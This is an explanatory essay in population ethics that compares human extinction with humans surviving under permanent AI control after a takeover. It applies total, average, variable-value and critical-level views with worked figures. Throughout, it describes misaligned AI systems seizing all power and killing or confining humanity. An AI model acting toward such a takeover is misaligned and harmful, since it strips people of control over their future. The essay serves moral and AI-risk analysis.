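# Human survival under AI control compared with human extinction: person-affecting and impersonal views

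## The outcomes compared and the two ways of valuing them

In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with the intentions of the people who built them, gain effectively all power over the world. They might kill everyone, or they might leave people alive, even in comfort, but permanently unable to decide their own future. How much better the second outcome is than the first depends largely on an old question in moral philosophy, which is whether the value of an outcome lies in the total good the world contains or in what happens to particular people.

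### Three outcomes

Extinction means that every human dies and none come after. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts an outcome as extinction only if the takeover causes the deaths and they are complete within 300 years of it. It counts people as alive if AI systems, with their consent, scan their brains and run them on computers, but as dead if the systems rewire their brains without consent so that they permanently approve of their new rulers. It does not count as extinction a case in which humans, well informed and able to carry on, choose to stop having children. Extinction could happen without any hostility, for example if factories and power plants spread over the planet and boiled the oceans, killing people as a by-product.

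Custodial survival, or custody for short, is the outcome in which humans go on living after the takeover but permanently lack control over their future. It could take several physical forms. The AI systems might leave the Earth intact, or wreck its surface and keep people in a shelter, or keep them only as uploads, meaning minds that run on computers. None of this would cost the systems much. Redwood Research estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay the systems' industrial expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach; uploads alone might cost something like a trillionth. A very weak preference for human survival could therefore be enough, although an impatient system, or several systems in a race with one another, might not act on it. (Redwood Research's guess is a 25% chance of extinction given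 a takeover.)

Life under AI control might be pleasant. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that very powerful AI systems could protect a human population using few of their resources, and could ensure that it flourishes as far as its allotted resources permit, provided the systems already have some regard for human interests. People might have families, schools, good medicine and local elections. But neither they nor their descendants could settle other stars, claim a larger allotment or remove the AI systems from power.

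Custody might also be horrible. Redwood Research notes that some outcomes for the survivors could be as bad as death or worse. If custody meant unrelieved misery, most people would prefer extinction even without a theory of value. The comparison here assumes a better kind of custody, in which every life is worth living, meaning that it is good on balance for the person who lives it.

The third outcome is the human-controlled future, in which humans keep control and the long-term future goes well. The definition includes the second condition because humans in full control could still ruin their prospects through war or tyranny. Custody would look much better compared with that kind of future than with the one used here.

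### Making people happy and making happy people

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, and by how much. Greaves argues in *Population axiology* that any plausible moral theory contains one, even a theory that forbids certain acts however good their results. Calling survival under AI control better than extinction therefore doesn't settle what anyone may do to bring it about. The outcomes compared here are whole histories of the world, from the remote past to the remote future, so the extinction outcome includes everyone who has lived so far but no one born later.

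Philosophers usually describe such a history by the people in it and each person's lifetime welfare, meaning how good or bad their whole life is for them. They assume that differences in welfare can be compared in size, so that one person's gain can be twice another's. Many theories also need a zero point, which they set where a life begins to be worth living. Most of the literature holds other possible values fixed, such as shared culture or whether people get what they deserve. This restriction matters for custody, because the loss of self-rule then counts only so far as it makes lives worse for the people living them.

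Suppose a couple have a daughter with asthma, and finding her a better doctor would make her life go better. Suppose they could also have a second child, who would have a good life and whose birth would leave the parents and the daughter exactly as well off as before. On an impersonal view, the second child's birth can make the world better, because an outcome can be better without being better for anyone in particular. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only because it is better or worse for particular people. Finding the doctor is an improvement on this view because it benefits the daughter. Having the second child is not, on the usual person-affecting reading, because nobody would have missed out if the couple had stopped at one child.

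Jan Narveson put the second position in a slogan that Greaves quotes: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Derek Parfit traced the disagreement to the form of a moral principle. In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, he gives "We ought to increase happiness" as an example of the impersonal form and "It is better to do what affects people for the better" as an example of the person-affecting form.

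Both positions are intuitively appealing. If good lives are good things, it seems natural that more of them would be better. Yet if the second child would improve the world, the couple presumably have some moral reason to conceive, and many people deny that they have even an easily outweighed one. Many of those who are neutral about creating a happy person still think it bad to create a miserable one. Custodial lives are stipulated to be worth living, so the question of creating miserable people does not arise when comparing custody with extinction.

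Writers define person-affecting and impersonal views differently. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses "person-affecting" for a perspective that considers the interests of people who exist now, and "impersonal" for one that considers all possible future generations. Other person-affecting views include everyone who will exist whatever we choose, or give some weight to people whose existence depends on the choice. Impersonal views also differ over how much value an extra life adds, and a species-neutral version would count the welfare of the AI systems too, if they have any.

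An AI takeover that ends in extinction cuts short the lives of the people then alive and prevents all later human lives. Custody avoids the first loss and part of the second. Most person-affecting and impersonal theories therefore rank custody above extinction, since people alive at the takeover gain years worth living and further good lives follow. These theories disagree mainly about how much better custody is. Greaves describes some exceptions, theories defended by David Heyd and Ralf Bader on which outcomes with different populations are often not comparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either.

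### The recovered share

A gap needs something to measure it against. The natural choice is the whole loss that extinction involves, which is the distance from extinction up to the human-controlled future. The recovered share is the fraction of that loss which custody avoids:

recovered share = (value of custody − value of extinction) ÷ (value of human-controlled future − value of extinction)

The measure was devised for this reference and is not a standard term in population ethics. A share of 0 means that custody and extinction are equally good, and a share of 1 means that custody is as good as the human-controlled future. If custody is worse than extinction, the share is negative. The share is undefined under a theory on which extinction and the human-controlled future are equally good, because the formula would divide by zero, or on which the outcomes are incomparable.

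The formula uses differences because theories of value have no common scale. If a theory gives extinction a value of 10, custody 14 and the human-controlled future 50 (invented numbers), the share is 4 ÷ 40, or one tenth. Doubling every value and adding 100 gives 120, 128 and 200, and the share is 8 ÷ 80, still one tenth. The subtractions remove the added 100, and the division cancels the doubling. Similarly, a day whose temperature is halfway between those of two others in Celsius is also halfway between them in Fahrenheit. Rescaling the values would change a plain ratio of custody to the human-controlled future, in this example from 14/50 to 128/200.

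Suppose the choice is between guaranteed custody and a gamble that yields the human-controlled future with probability p and extinction otherwise. On theories that rank gambles by their expected value, the two are equally good exactly when p equals the recovered share. If the share is one tenth, a 10% chance of the human-controlled future is as good as guaranteed custody. If the share is one in a trillion, almost any chance of the human-controlled future is better than guaranteed custody.

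Even a tiny share could represent billions of good lives, so custody could still be worth a great deal in absolute terms, although the loss would be many orders of magnitude larger. The share also does not show whether one theory attaches more importance to the whole matter than another, because it measures each theory's gap against that theory's own maximum.

### The shared case

Applying all the theories to the same numbers shows how far they diverge. The numbers below are stipulated. Some take their order of magnitude from published estimates, but none is a forecast of what a takeover would bring. A unit of welfare can be read loosely as one year of good life.

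| Outcome | People alive at the takeover | Later human lives | Average lifetime welfare of later lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | all 8 billion die | none | none |
| Custody | all 8 billion live on | 10¹⁶ | 60 |
| Custody, small variant | 1 million live on | about 1.25 × 10⁷ | 60 |
| Human-controlled future | all 8 billion live on | 10³⁰ | 80 |

Every outcome also includes the same past of 10¹¹ lives, counting people now alive, with an average lifetime welfare of 40 up to the day of the takeover. The number of lives comes from an estimate that about 100 billion people have ever been born, which *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) uses as a point of comparison. Choices made now can change only the unfinished lives among these, but the case includes them all because on some theories the value of adding people depends on who else has ever lived.

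The 8 billion people alive at the takeover have 40 years left to live on average, or 320 billion years in total. Bostrom's working paper gets the 40 by subtracting a median age of a little over 30 from a world life expectancy at birth of roughly 73, then rounding. This is crude, because people who have already reached 30 can expect to live past 73, and it assumes no great advance in medicine, but it is adequate as a starting figure.

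The case takes its figure for the later lives in custody from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, it has room for at least 10¹⁶ (10,000 trillion) lives of normal length. Bostrom meant this as a cautious figure for humanity's potential on Earth, but it is generous for custody because the AI systems would have to look after people for a billion years. Newberry's estimate for an Earth-bound humanity is much lower, at 100 trillion lives or more, because it assumes 11 billion lives a century for only a million years. That span is based on natural extinction risks, and powerful AI systems could presumably shield humans from most of them.

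The figure of 10³⁰ lives in the human-controlled future is Newberry's estimate for a humanity that may settle space and may come to include digital persons. It is an expected number, meaning an average over scenarios weighted by their probability, and Newberry presents it as speculative. Even a less extravagant scenario, in which only biological humans settle the Solar System, would give around 10²⁷ lives. Bostrom's figures for how many lives are physically possible are far higher. He gives a lower bound of 10⁵² lives of ordinary length if future minds run mainly on computers. The shared case leaves out the uncertainty in Newberry's estimate and treats 10³⁰ as the number of people who will live if humans keep control.

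The human-controlled future then has a hundred trillion later lives for each one in custody. Nearly all of that difference comes from space settlement and digital minds. If humans in control never left the Earth and their later lives also numbered 10¹⁶, the two outcomes would differ only in the welfare of those lives, which is 60 in custody and 80 under human control. No source supports these welfare levels. They reflect the assumption that people in custody live better than most people have so far, but less well than people who run their own affairs.

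In the small variant, the AI systems keep one million people in custody and everyone else dies in the takeover. The population stays at one million for a thousand years and then ends. At 80 years per life, that is 1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 80, or about 12.5 million lives.

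## Parfit's comparison and the total view

Parfit closes *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asks which of the two differences is greater. He believes most people would choose the difference between peace and the first war, where nearly all the deaths occur, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

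Parfit's reason is that most of human history may still be to come. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If all of that possible history were a day, everything so far would last a fraction of a second. A war that killed everyone would prevent the rest of that history, which could still happen after a war that killed billions but left survivors.

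Parfit expects agreement from two groups who value very different things. Classical utilitarians would argue that extinction would vastly reduce the possible sum of happiness. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just worldwide community. They would regret extinction because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in future centuries.

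How the second group should rank custody is unclear. People under AI rule could still compose music and do mathematics, though AI systems might already have proved the theorems. But they could not achieve a just worldwide community if such a community has to govern itself. The utilitarian group can give a more definite answer because it only needs to add up welfare.

A war that killed 99% of today's population would leave about 80 million survivors. Parfit does not discuss how they would fare, but his argument depends on their recovery, which would leave the long-term future intact despite the very many deaths. If the survivors dwindled, or stayed few in number indefinitely, both the 99% war and the 100% war would destroy most of the possible future, and the difference between them would be much smaller.

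Custody reverses this, because in the shared case nobody alive at the takeover dies from it, but nearly all the later lives that would have existed under human control never begin. Someone who counts only the people already alive will therefore judge custody nearly as good as peace, while someone who counts future lives equally will judge it nearly as bad as extinction.

### The sum and the share

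The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare over all lives. If wᵢ is the lifetime welfare of person i, the value V of a history containing n people, past, present and future, is

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

The 10¹¹ lives up to the takeover contribute the same 4 × 10¹² units to every outcome, so they cancel when one outcome is subtracted from another. Custody adds the remaining years of the 8 billion survivors, which come to 3.2 × 10¹¹ units, and 10¹⁶ later lives at 60 units each, which come to 6 × 10¹⁷. The human-controlled future adds the same remaining years and 10³⁰ later lives at 80 units each, or 8 × 10³¹. This gives

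recovered share = (3.2 × 10¹¹ + 6 × 10¹⁷) ÷ (3.2 × 10¹¹ + 8 × 10³¹) ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁵

or about one part in 130 trillion. The same arithmetic works for Parfit's first war, with the human-controlled future in the place of peace. The middle column below counts only the years left to people alive at the catastrophe, and treats a year in custody as being as good as any other.

| Outcome | Share, counting only people already alive | Share on the total view |
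|---|---|---|
| War that kills 99%, with full recovery | 0.01 | short of 1 by 4 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Custody | 1 | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Custody, small variant | 0.000125 | about 10⁻²³ |

The figures for the small variant, in which one million people survive, are close to those for extinction in both columns. The two ways of counting give different results for takeovers that spare most people.

On the total view, the survivors' remaining years make up about half a millionth of custody's value. If the AI systems killed everyone now alive and raised a new population from stored embryos, with the same number of later lives, the share would be unchanged to six significant figures. Many people would regard that as far worse than an outcome in which the 8 billion live on. It is also worse on the total view, but by too little to affect the comparison.

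On the total view, custody is bad because it contains few people, and to a much smaller extent because they live less well. If the AI systems let the custodial population grow to 10²¹ lives, custody's value would rise to 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the human-controlled future's. If they kept more than 8 × 10³¹ people at a welfare of 1 each, custody would be better than the human-controlled future. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) describes this kind of case, in which a larger population is better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. He compares such a population to a vast heap of milk bottles with one drop in each, which together can hold more milk than a few full ones.

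### What makes the share so small

The share of the loss that custody avoids depends mostly on the size of the reachable future. If humans in control stayed on Earth and had only as many later lives as they would under custody, the share would be 0.75. With 10²⁷ lives across the Solar System it would be 7.5 × 10⁻¹², and with Bostrom's 10⁵² lives it would be 7.5 × 10⁻³⁷. Custody is the same in all three calculations. A person who accepts the total view but doubts that humans will ever settle space or run minds on computers should therefore think that custody avoids most of the loss.

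The total view also gives people who may never exist the same weight as people who already do. If later lives received a weight of one in a million, the share would still be only about 10⁻¹⁴, because the weight reduces the value of later lives equally under custody and in the human-controlled future. The share would reach one half only if the weight fell to about 4 × 10⁻²¹, when the later lives of the human-controlled future would together count for as much as the remaining years of the 8 billion people already alive. At a weight of zero, the share is 1. A compromise that gives possible people a weight of a tenth or a thousandth is therefore very close to the total view in practice.

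The sum counts welfare equally whenever it occurs, whereas a pure discount rate would give later welfare less weight. At 1% a year, welfare 5,000 years away counts for about 2.5 × 10⁻²² of its full value. If all the later lives in the human-controlled future came after that date, their 8 × 10³¹ units would shrink to about 2 × 10¹⁰, less than a tenth of the welfare that people now alive have left. The comparison would then depend on the first few centuries. If the Earth had the same population under AI control as under human control in that period, the share would be above three quarters. Discounting would make much less difference if the vast population arrived within a few hundred years, which computer-based minds might make possible.

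Additivity means that each life adds its own welfare to the total, however many other lives there are. Dropping it can change the answer enormously. Suppose that every tenfold increase in total welfare adds the same amount of value, which is an illustration and not a theory that anyone defends. Total welfare is 4 × 10¹² with extinction, about 6 × 10¹⁷ with custody and 8 × 10³¹ with human control. Custody is then 5.2 tenfold steps above extinction and human control is 19.3, so the share is 5.2/19.3, or about 0.27.

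### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, applies the same kind of sum to choices about technology, estimating how many lives humanity forgoes by delaying the settlement of space. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. A computer drawing on one star's resources might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. Computers across the supercluster could therefore run about 10³⁸ human minds at once. If each life lasts a century, each century of delay means forgoing about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second.

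Bostrom also gives a figure that counts only biological humans. If 10 billion could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would mean over 10¹³ fewer lives. He assumes these lives would be worth living. He considers this a weak assumption because people commonly think most present lives are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle galaxies could presumably provide decent conditions.

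These numbers seem to show that a utilitarian should speed up technology at almost any cost, because arriving one second earlier would create more lives than any ordinary charity could save. Bostrom then argues that the right lesson is to pursue safety. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. Delay loses a sliver of the period in which people could live among the stars, but a catastrophe loses all of it. If that period is a billion years or more, one per cent of it is at least 10 million years, so lowering the risk of catastrophe by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. His maxim for utilitarians is to minimise existential risk. (He reaches a different verdict for person-affecting utilitarians, who also need progress to be fast enough to help people now alive.)

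Bostrom's existential risks include any outcome that permanently and drastically curtails the potential of intelligent life from Earth, so the maxim applies to custody as well as extinction. His method of trading time against risk shows how little the two differ in value. If the 10³⁰ lives of the human-controlled future were spread evenly over a billion years, custody would contain as much later welfare as about four minutes of that future. A one-in-a-trillion chance of human control, with extinction otherwise, would be worth over a hundred times as much as guaranteed custody.

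Bostrom allows for some departures from the pure sum. His conclusion can hold when part of the good is something like diversity, which may grow more slowly as the population rises, provided that another significant part keeps adding up. It can also hold with some discounting, but how much depends on how soon the large population arrives. The 1% discounting in the example above would be too much if settlement were thousands of years away.

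### Whether survivors recover

Parfit's comparison assumes that the population would recover from any catastrophe that leaves survivors. The economists Alexandrie and Eden (2023) challenge this assumption in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* They accept for the sake of argument that value rises in proportion to the number of good lives and that most of those lives lie in the far future. But they dispute the further claim that preventing extinction does more for long-run population than preventing any smaller catastrophe, since that claim depends on such a recovery.

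Their measure, the long-term value ratio, is the percentage of all present and future lives lost in a catastrophe divided by the percentage of current lives lost. They reason that governments care mainly about people now alive, and have already spread their spending so that an extra dollar does equal good for those people whichever risk it goes to. A donor who cares about all generations should then look for risks whose long-run damage is large relative to the immediate deaths. Extinction has a ratio of 1, because both percentages are 100. A catastrophe followed by full recovery has a ratio below 1.

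Alexandrie and Eden look for recovery in three models of how people decide how many children to have:

- In the Malthusian model, limited natural resources hold the population down. Deaths leave more land and income for each survivor, people have more children, and the population returns to its old level.
- In the social determinants model, custom fixes family size. A disaster that kills half the population leaves it half as large as it would otherwise have been, indefinitely, and the ratio is 1.
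- In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use for modern fertility, parents weigh children against consumption. A shortage of workers raises wages, so parents can afford more children, but time spent raising them costs more in lost pay. In the authors' calibration, losing more than about 13% of the population leads to an even larger percentage loss in the long run, though they warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

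Many disasters destroy factories and cities as well as people. If a war kills half the population and destroys half the capital, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages stay the same, so the economic models predict no increase in family size, and the population remains half what it would have been without the war. In a later summary of the work, Alexandrie adds that even the Malthusian model predicts no recovery if the disaster destroys natural resources in the same proportion.

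This would overturn Parfit's ranking even on the total view. If a war killed 99% of people, destroyed 99% of everything used in production, and left the population permanently at 1% of its former path, it would cost 99% of the future. Killing the survivors would cost only the last 1%, so the first loss would be 99 times as large as the second. But this result requires families to follow the same economic rule for as long as humanity exists. Alexandrie and Eden themselves call it questionable to assume that the Barro-Becker model holds indefinitely, since technology may change how people reproduce. Their doubt about recovery is serious over a few centuries, but it is hard to believe that 80 million people would fail to repopulate a nearly empty planet over a billion years.

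Their work matters less to the recovered share than to Parfit's comparison, because the size of a custodial population depends on what the AI systems permit. It could matter if a takeover killed half of humanity, wrecked half the economy and then left the survivors to themselves on Earth. Without recovery, custody would contain half as many later lives, and its share would fall from 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ to about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. The long-term value ratio is undefined for custody in the shared case, which prevents nearly 100% of future lives but ends no current ones, so the formula divides by zero. The derivation also assumes that governments already spend something on every risk, but a government that counted only current lives would have no reason to spend anything on preventing a takeover in which nobody dies. A donor who holds the total view might therefore find custody even more neglected than extinction.

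### Continuing risk

A vast future adds little to an expected total if people are unlikely to survive long enough to have it. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, notes that people who stress the size of the future often put the risk of existential catastrophe this century very high, at something like 20%. His simplest model gives each century of human existence the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

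v × (1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand.

Reducing the risk is worth surprisingly little in this model. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, without changing later risks, has a value of f × v. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. Eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century, because the survivors face the same risk in the next. Reducing the risk is worth more if later centuries contain more good. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth about 4.5 present centuries, while cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000.

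In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies continuing risk to published estimates of future population. If the risk is 20% a century and people are spread evenly over time, the estimate of 10²⁷ lives in the Solar System falls to 4 × 10¹⁹ expected lives, and Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ lives on Earth falls to 4 × 10⁹. Whether this raises the recovered share depends on whether people in custody face the same risk. The table below keeps the welfare levels of the shared case and the survivors' remaining years.

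| Risk of extinction per century | Later lives in custody | Later lives under human control | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; humans settle the Solar System | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 20% either way; humans settle the Solar System | 4 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20% under human control only; humans settle the Solar System | 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | about 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20% under human control only; humans stay on Earth | 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁹ | about 940,000 |

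In the last row, custody is far better than human control because AI systems keep people safe for a billion years, while humans left to themselves soon die out. (This differs from the human-controlled future in the shared case, which goes well by definition.) AI systems strong enough to rule forever could presumably stop people from releasing engineered diseases or fighting nuclear wars. But for custody to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting those 10 million centuries, the risk of its failing must stay below about two in a million per century.

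The asymmetry is also doubtful because humans who had kept control would probably have powerful AI systems to help them manage dangers. They would also have already avoided an AI takeover, the danger that accounts for much of the high risk people now estimate. Thorstad leaves open the argument that AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single body able to control such risks. He examines other reasons to expect the risk to fall, such as growing wisdom, greater wealth and the settlement of space, and finds them inconclusive.

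The result depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. If people faced a 20% risk each century for two centuries and then became safe, they would have a 64% chance of reaching safety. Even if custody carried no risk, the share in the shared case would rise only from 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ to about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴. With fifty such centuries, the chance of reaching safety would fall to about one in 70,000, and the share would rise to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

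In his second paper, Thorstad argues that the future may also be small because people may choose to have few children. He cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at about 1.66 births per woman. If 30 billion more people were born whether in custody or under human control, the share would be about 0.78. If the AI systems instead sustained the custodial population until it totaled 10¹⁶ lives, custody would be over 200,000 times as valuable as human control, measured from extinction. The projection extends present trends and leaves out digital people.

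On the total view, the share is tiny even for someone unsure whether the future will be short or vast, because the largest possibilities account for most of the expected total. If these small futures have a 99% probability and the shared case's 10³⁰ lives have a 1% probability, the expected total is 10²⁸ lives and the share is about 7.5 × 10⁻¹³. With custody's 10¹⁶ lives guaranteed, the share approaches 1 only if the chance of the vast future falls to about one in 130 trillion.

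## Average, variable-value and critical-level views

Someone can hold an impersonal view without adding up welfare as the total view does. Most philosophers who do so want to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The total view implies this conclusion. On that view, for example, the vast custodial population at a welfare of 1 was better than the human-controlled future.

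Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion requires rejecting at least one plausible step in an argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*. In an example with invented numbers, ten billion people have welfare 80, and another ten billion are then added at 40 without affecting the first group. The added lives are worth living, so adding them seems not to make things worse. A population of twenty billion people who all have 61 seems better than this mixed population, because the average is 61 rather than 60 and there is no inequality. If both judgments are right, a population of twenty billion at 61 is better than one of ten billion at 80, and repeating the steps leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living.

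The first step of the argument fails on average, variable-value and critical-level views, because on all of them adding a good life can make an outcome worse. This matters for an AI takeover because, on an impersonal view, almost all that human survival under AI control adds compared with extinction is more lives.

### The average view

The average view measures an outcome by the average lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives:

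V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) ÷ n

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because a population whose lives are barely worth living has a low average however large it is. Few philosophers accept the view, but Grill (2023) argues in *The Sum of Averages* that they dismiss it too quickly. A very high average means that many people must be living great lives, whereas a huge total may only mean that there are very many people.

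In the shared case, extinction leaves the average at 40, the level of the 10¹¹ lives up to the takeover. Custody raises it to just under 60, because its 10¹⁶ later lives far outnumber the earlier ones, and the human-controlled future raises it to almost exactly 80. The recovered share is therefore (60 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40), or about one half, compared with one part in 130 trillion on the total view. Guaranteed custody is about as good as a 50% chance of the human-controlled future and a 50% chance of extinction. If the AI systems allowed only a thousandth as many later lives, the share would still be 0.496.

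The size of the later population does matter when it is small compared with the past population. In the small variant, 12.5 million later lives at 60 are added to 10¹¹ lives at 40. Together with the remaining years of the million survivors, they raise the average by only 0.0029. The share is about 7 × 10⁻⁵, of which the later lives contribute 6 × 10⁻⁵.

Suppose instead that the AI systems looked after people so well that lives in custody reached a welfare of 90. About 370 billion of these lives would lift the average above 80, and custody would then be better, on the average view, than a future with 10³⁰ free people at 80. At today's population, it would take less than 4,000 years for that many people to live in custody. Grill uses the name Minimalism for this kind of objection, which is that on the average view a very small population can be better than a very large one even when everyone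 in the large one is doing well.

An advocate can reply that it is strange to want a large population for its own sake. The number of future people does not seem important to Grill as long as there are enough of them for rich and varied lives and the population continues through time. Custody with 370 billion people would meet the first condition but not the second, and the plain average gives no weight to that failure. The example is therefore strong evidence that the average view leaves something out, but weaker evidence that numbers should count in proportion, since the total view makes an equally uncomfortable trade in the other direction.

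Grill's own proposal also counts how long humanity lasts. It takes the average lifetime welfare of the people born in each year and sums those averages over all years. If a year without births counts as zero, and humans would last a billion years either in custody or in control, custody adds 60 for each year and the human-controlled future adds 80, so the share is 0.75 whatever the size of the populations. The small variant has a share of less than one in a million because it lasts only a thousand years, but a population of one million that lasted a billion years would also have a share of 0.75. The drawback is a Repugnant Conclusion about time, which the philosopher Thomas Hurka pointed out in 1982. More than 80 billion years of lives at welfare 1 would outrank a billion years at 80. Grill accepts this as a consequence of valuing humanity's survival.

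The main reason for counting year by year is an objection that Parfit illustrated with ancient Egypt. On the plain average view, whether a new life improves the world depends on how well people lived thousands of years ago. If historians discovered that the past average was 65 rather than 40, custody at 60 would lower the average, and the share would be −⅓. It is hard to believe that research into the lives of ancient Egyptians could show that human extinction is better than custody. On Grill's version, the discovery would make no difference, because the same past years appear in every outcome and cancel out.

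Another objection, that the average view favours the early death of anyone whose life is going worse than average, applies only to versions that average welfare moment by moment. As Grill notes, when the average covers whole lives, dying early usually lowers a person's lifetime welfare and therefore the average.

The charge of sadism is harder to answer, and it also applies to Grill's version. Imagine that the AI systems kill everyone and later create either a million people at welfare −10, whose lives are worse than nothing, or a billion people at welfare 30. Adding the million miserable lives would lower the average from 40 by 0.0005, while adding the billion good lives would lower it by about 0.1. On the average view, the miserable population is therefore better, an instance of what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion.

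### Variable-value views

Hurka proposed a compromise in 1983. When few people exist, an extra good life should count for nearly its full welfare, as on the total view. When very many exist, it should count for little, and average welfare should matter most. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng later gave the idea a fully specified form, in which the value of an outcome is average welfare multiplied by a function f of the number of lives:

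V = average welfare × f(n)

Variable-value views multiply average wellbeing by a function f of the population size n. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2022) explains that a constant f gives the average view, while an f that rises in proportion to n gives the total view. These views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion if and only if f has an upper limit.

Spears and Stefánsson, in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, use a convenient function of this kind:

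f(n) = 1 − e^(−n/α)

It rises almost in a straight line at first, reaches about 63% of its ceiling when the population equals α, and then flattens out. α therefore determines how many lives it takes before further ones add little. In the shared case, the share varies greatly with α.

| α, the scale on which extra lives stop adding much | Recovered share |
|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 0.50 |
| 10¹¹ | 0.63 |
| 10¹³ | 0.75 |
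| 10¹⁶ | 0.47 |
| 10²⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10³⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10³³ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

At the top of the table, all three populations are well past the point where f flattens out, so only the averages of 40, 60 and 80 matter. At α = 10¹³, the past is too small to have much value, while custody and the human-controlled future both have nearly the full value for their size, so the share is close to 60/80. Once α exceeds the custodial population, the share falls quickly, and by 10³³ the result matches the total view.

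An advocate who picks 10¹³ can therefore say that custody avoids three quarters of the loss. Spears and Stefánsson offer a way to test whether that choice is defensible. They ask the reader to imagine that the future is vast and that most people in it live far better than anyone does today. Would adding one more life that is excellent by present standards, such as that of a happy professor in a rich country, make the history of the world worse? They expect nearly everyone to answer no. But the extra life lowers the average, so that answer requires f to still be rising fast enough to compensate, which puts a lower limit on α.

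Their example has 120 billion past lives at welfare 1, a billion excellent present-day lives at 2, and a trillion future lives at 10. Adding one more life at 2 does no harm only if α is at least 2.3 × 10¹². With α at that value, they compare ten billion people who have very high welfare with a larger population at 1% of that welfare level. The larger population is better once it passes a trillion on the total view, or 1.3 trillion on the calibrated view. Someone who found the first result repugnant would presumably find the second repugnant too.

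The same test applies to the shared case. Suppose we add one excellent present-day life, with a welfare of 70, to the human-controlled future, where 10³⁰ people average 80. α must be at least 3 × 10²⁹ for this addition not to make things worse. The share is then at most about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is less than four times the total view's figure. Setting α at 10¹³ means accepting that adding such a life makes a world like this one worse.

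Some advocates might accept this, because the damage to the average is less than one part in 10²⁹ and nobody is worse off. Spears and Stefánsson mention another way out, which is to put a ceiling on how much any one person's welfare can add to an outcome's value. Great gains for people who are already very well off would then eventually count for nothing. (They do not themselves think that a theory has to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and suggest that it may be time to learn to live with it.)

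Variable-value views with a bounded f also imply the Sadistic Conclusion. Bossert and colleagues prove a related result for a much broader class of theories, including critical-level views. If any inequality within a given group becomes negligible as the total population grows, every theory in the class that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion. A defender of the average view can fairly reply that its rivals also imply the Sadistic Conclusion, which is the average view's most embarrassing result.

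### Critical levels

Critical-level views keep the sum but raise the bar that a life has to clear. A life improves the world only if its welfare is above a fixed level c, so the value of an outcome is

V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

Setting c at zero gives the total view. When c is positive, lives barely above zero count against an outcome, so no number of them can outweigh a flourishing population, and the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow. The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson introduced the theory in 1984. In *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (1995), they and Walter Bossert also supported it with a condition called independence of the utilities of the dead, under which the welfare of people whose lives are over does not affect the ranking of what happens next. Critical-level views satisfy this condition and so avoid the worry about ancient Egypt, unlike the average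 view.

With the critical level c at 70, each later life in custody has a welfare of 60 and so subtracts 10. The 10¹⁶ later lives together subtract 10¹⁷, which far outweighs the 3.2 × 10¹¹ years left to the people alive at the takeover. Custody is therefore worse than extinction, even though every life in it is worth living and 8 billion people escape being killed. Each later life in the human-controlled future adds 10, so that outcome is still far better than extinction, and the share is about −10⁻¹⁴.

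The small variant is also worse than extinction, but only by 85 million units, which gives the stranger result that a takeover that kills all but a million people ranks above one that spares everybody. The highest-ranked form of custody would be one in which all 8 billion people live out their lives and have no children, which would be better than extinction by the full 3.2 × 10¹¹ units.

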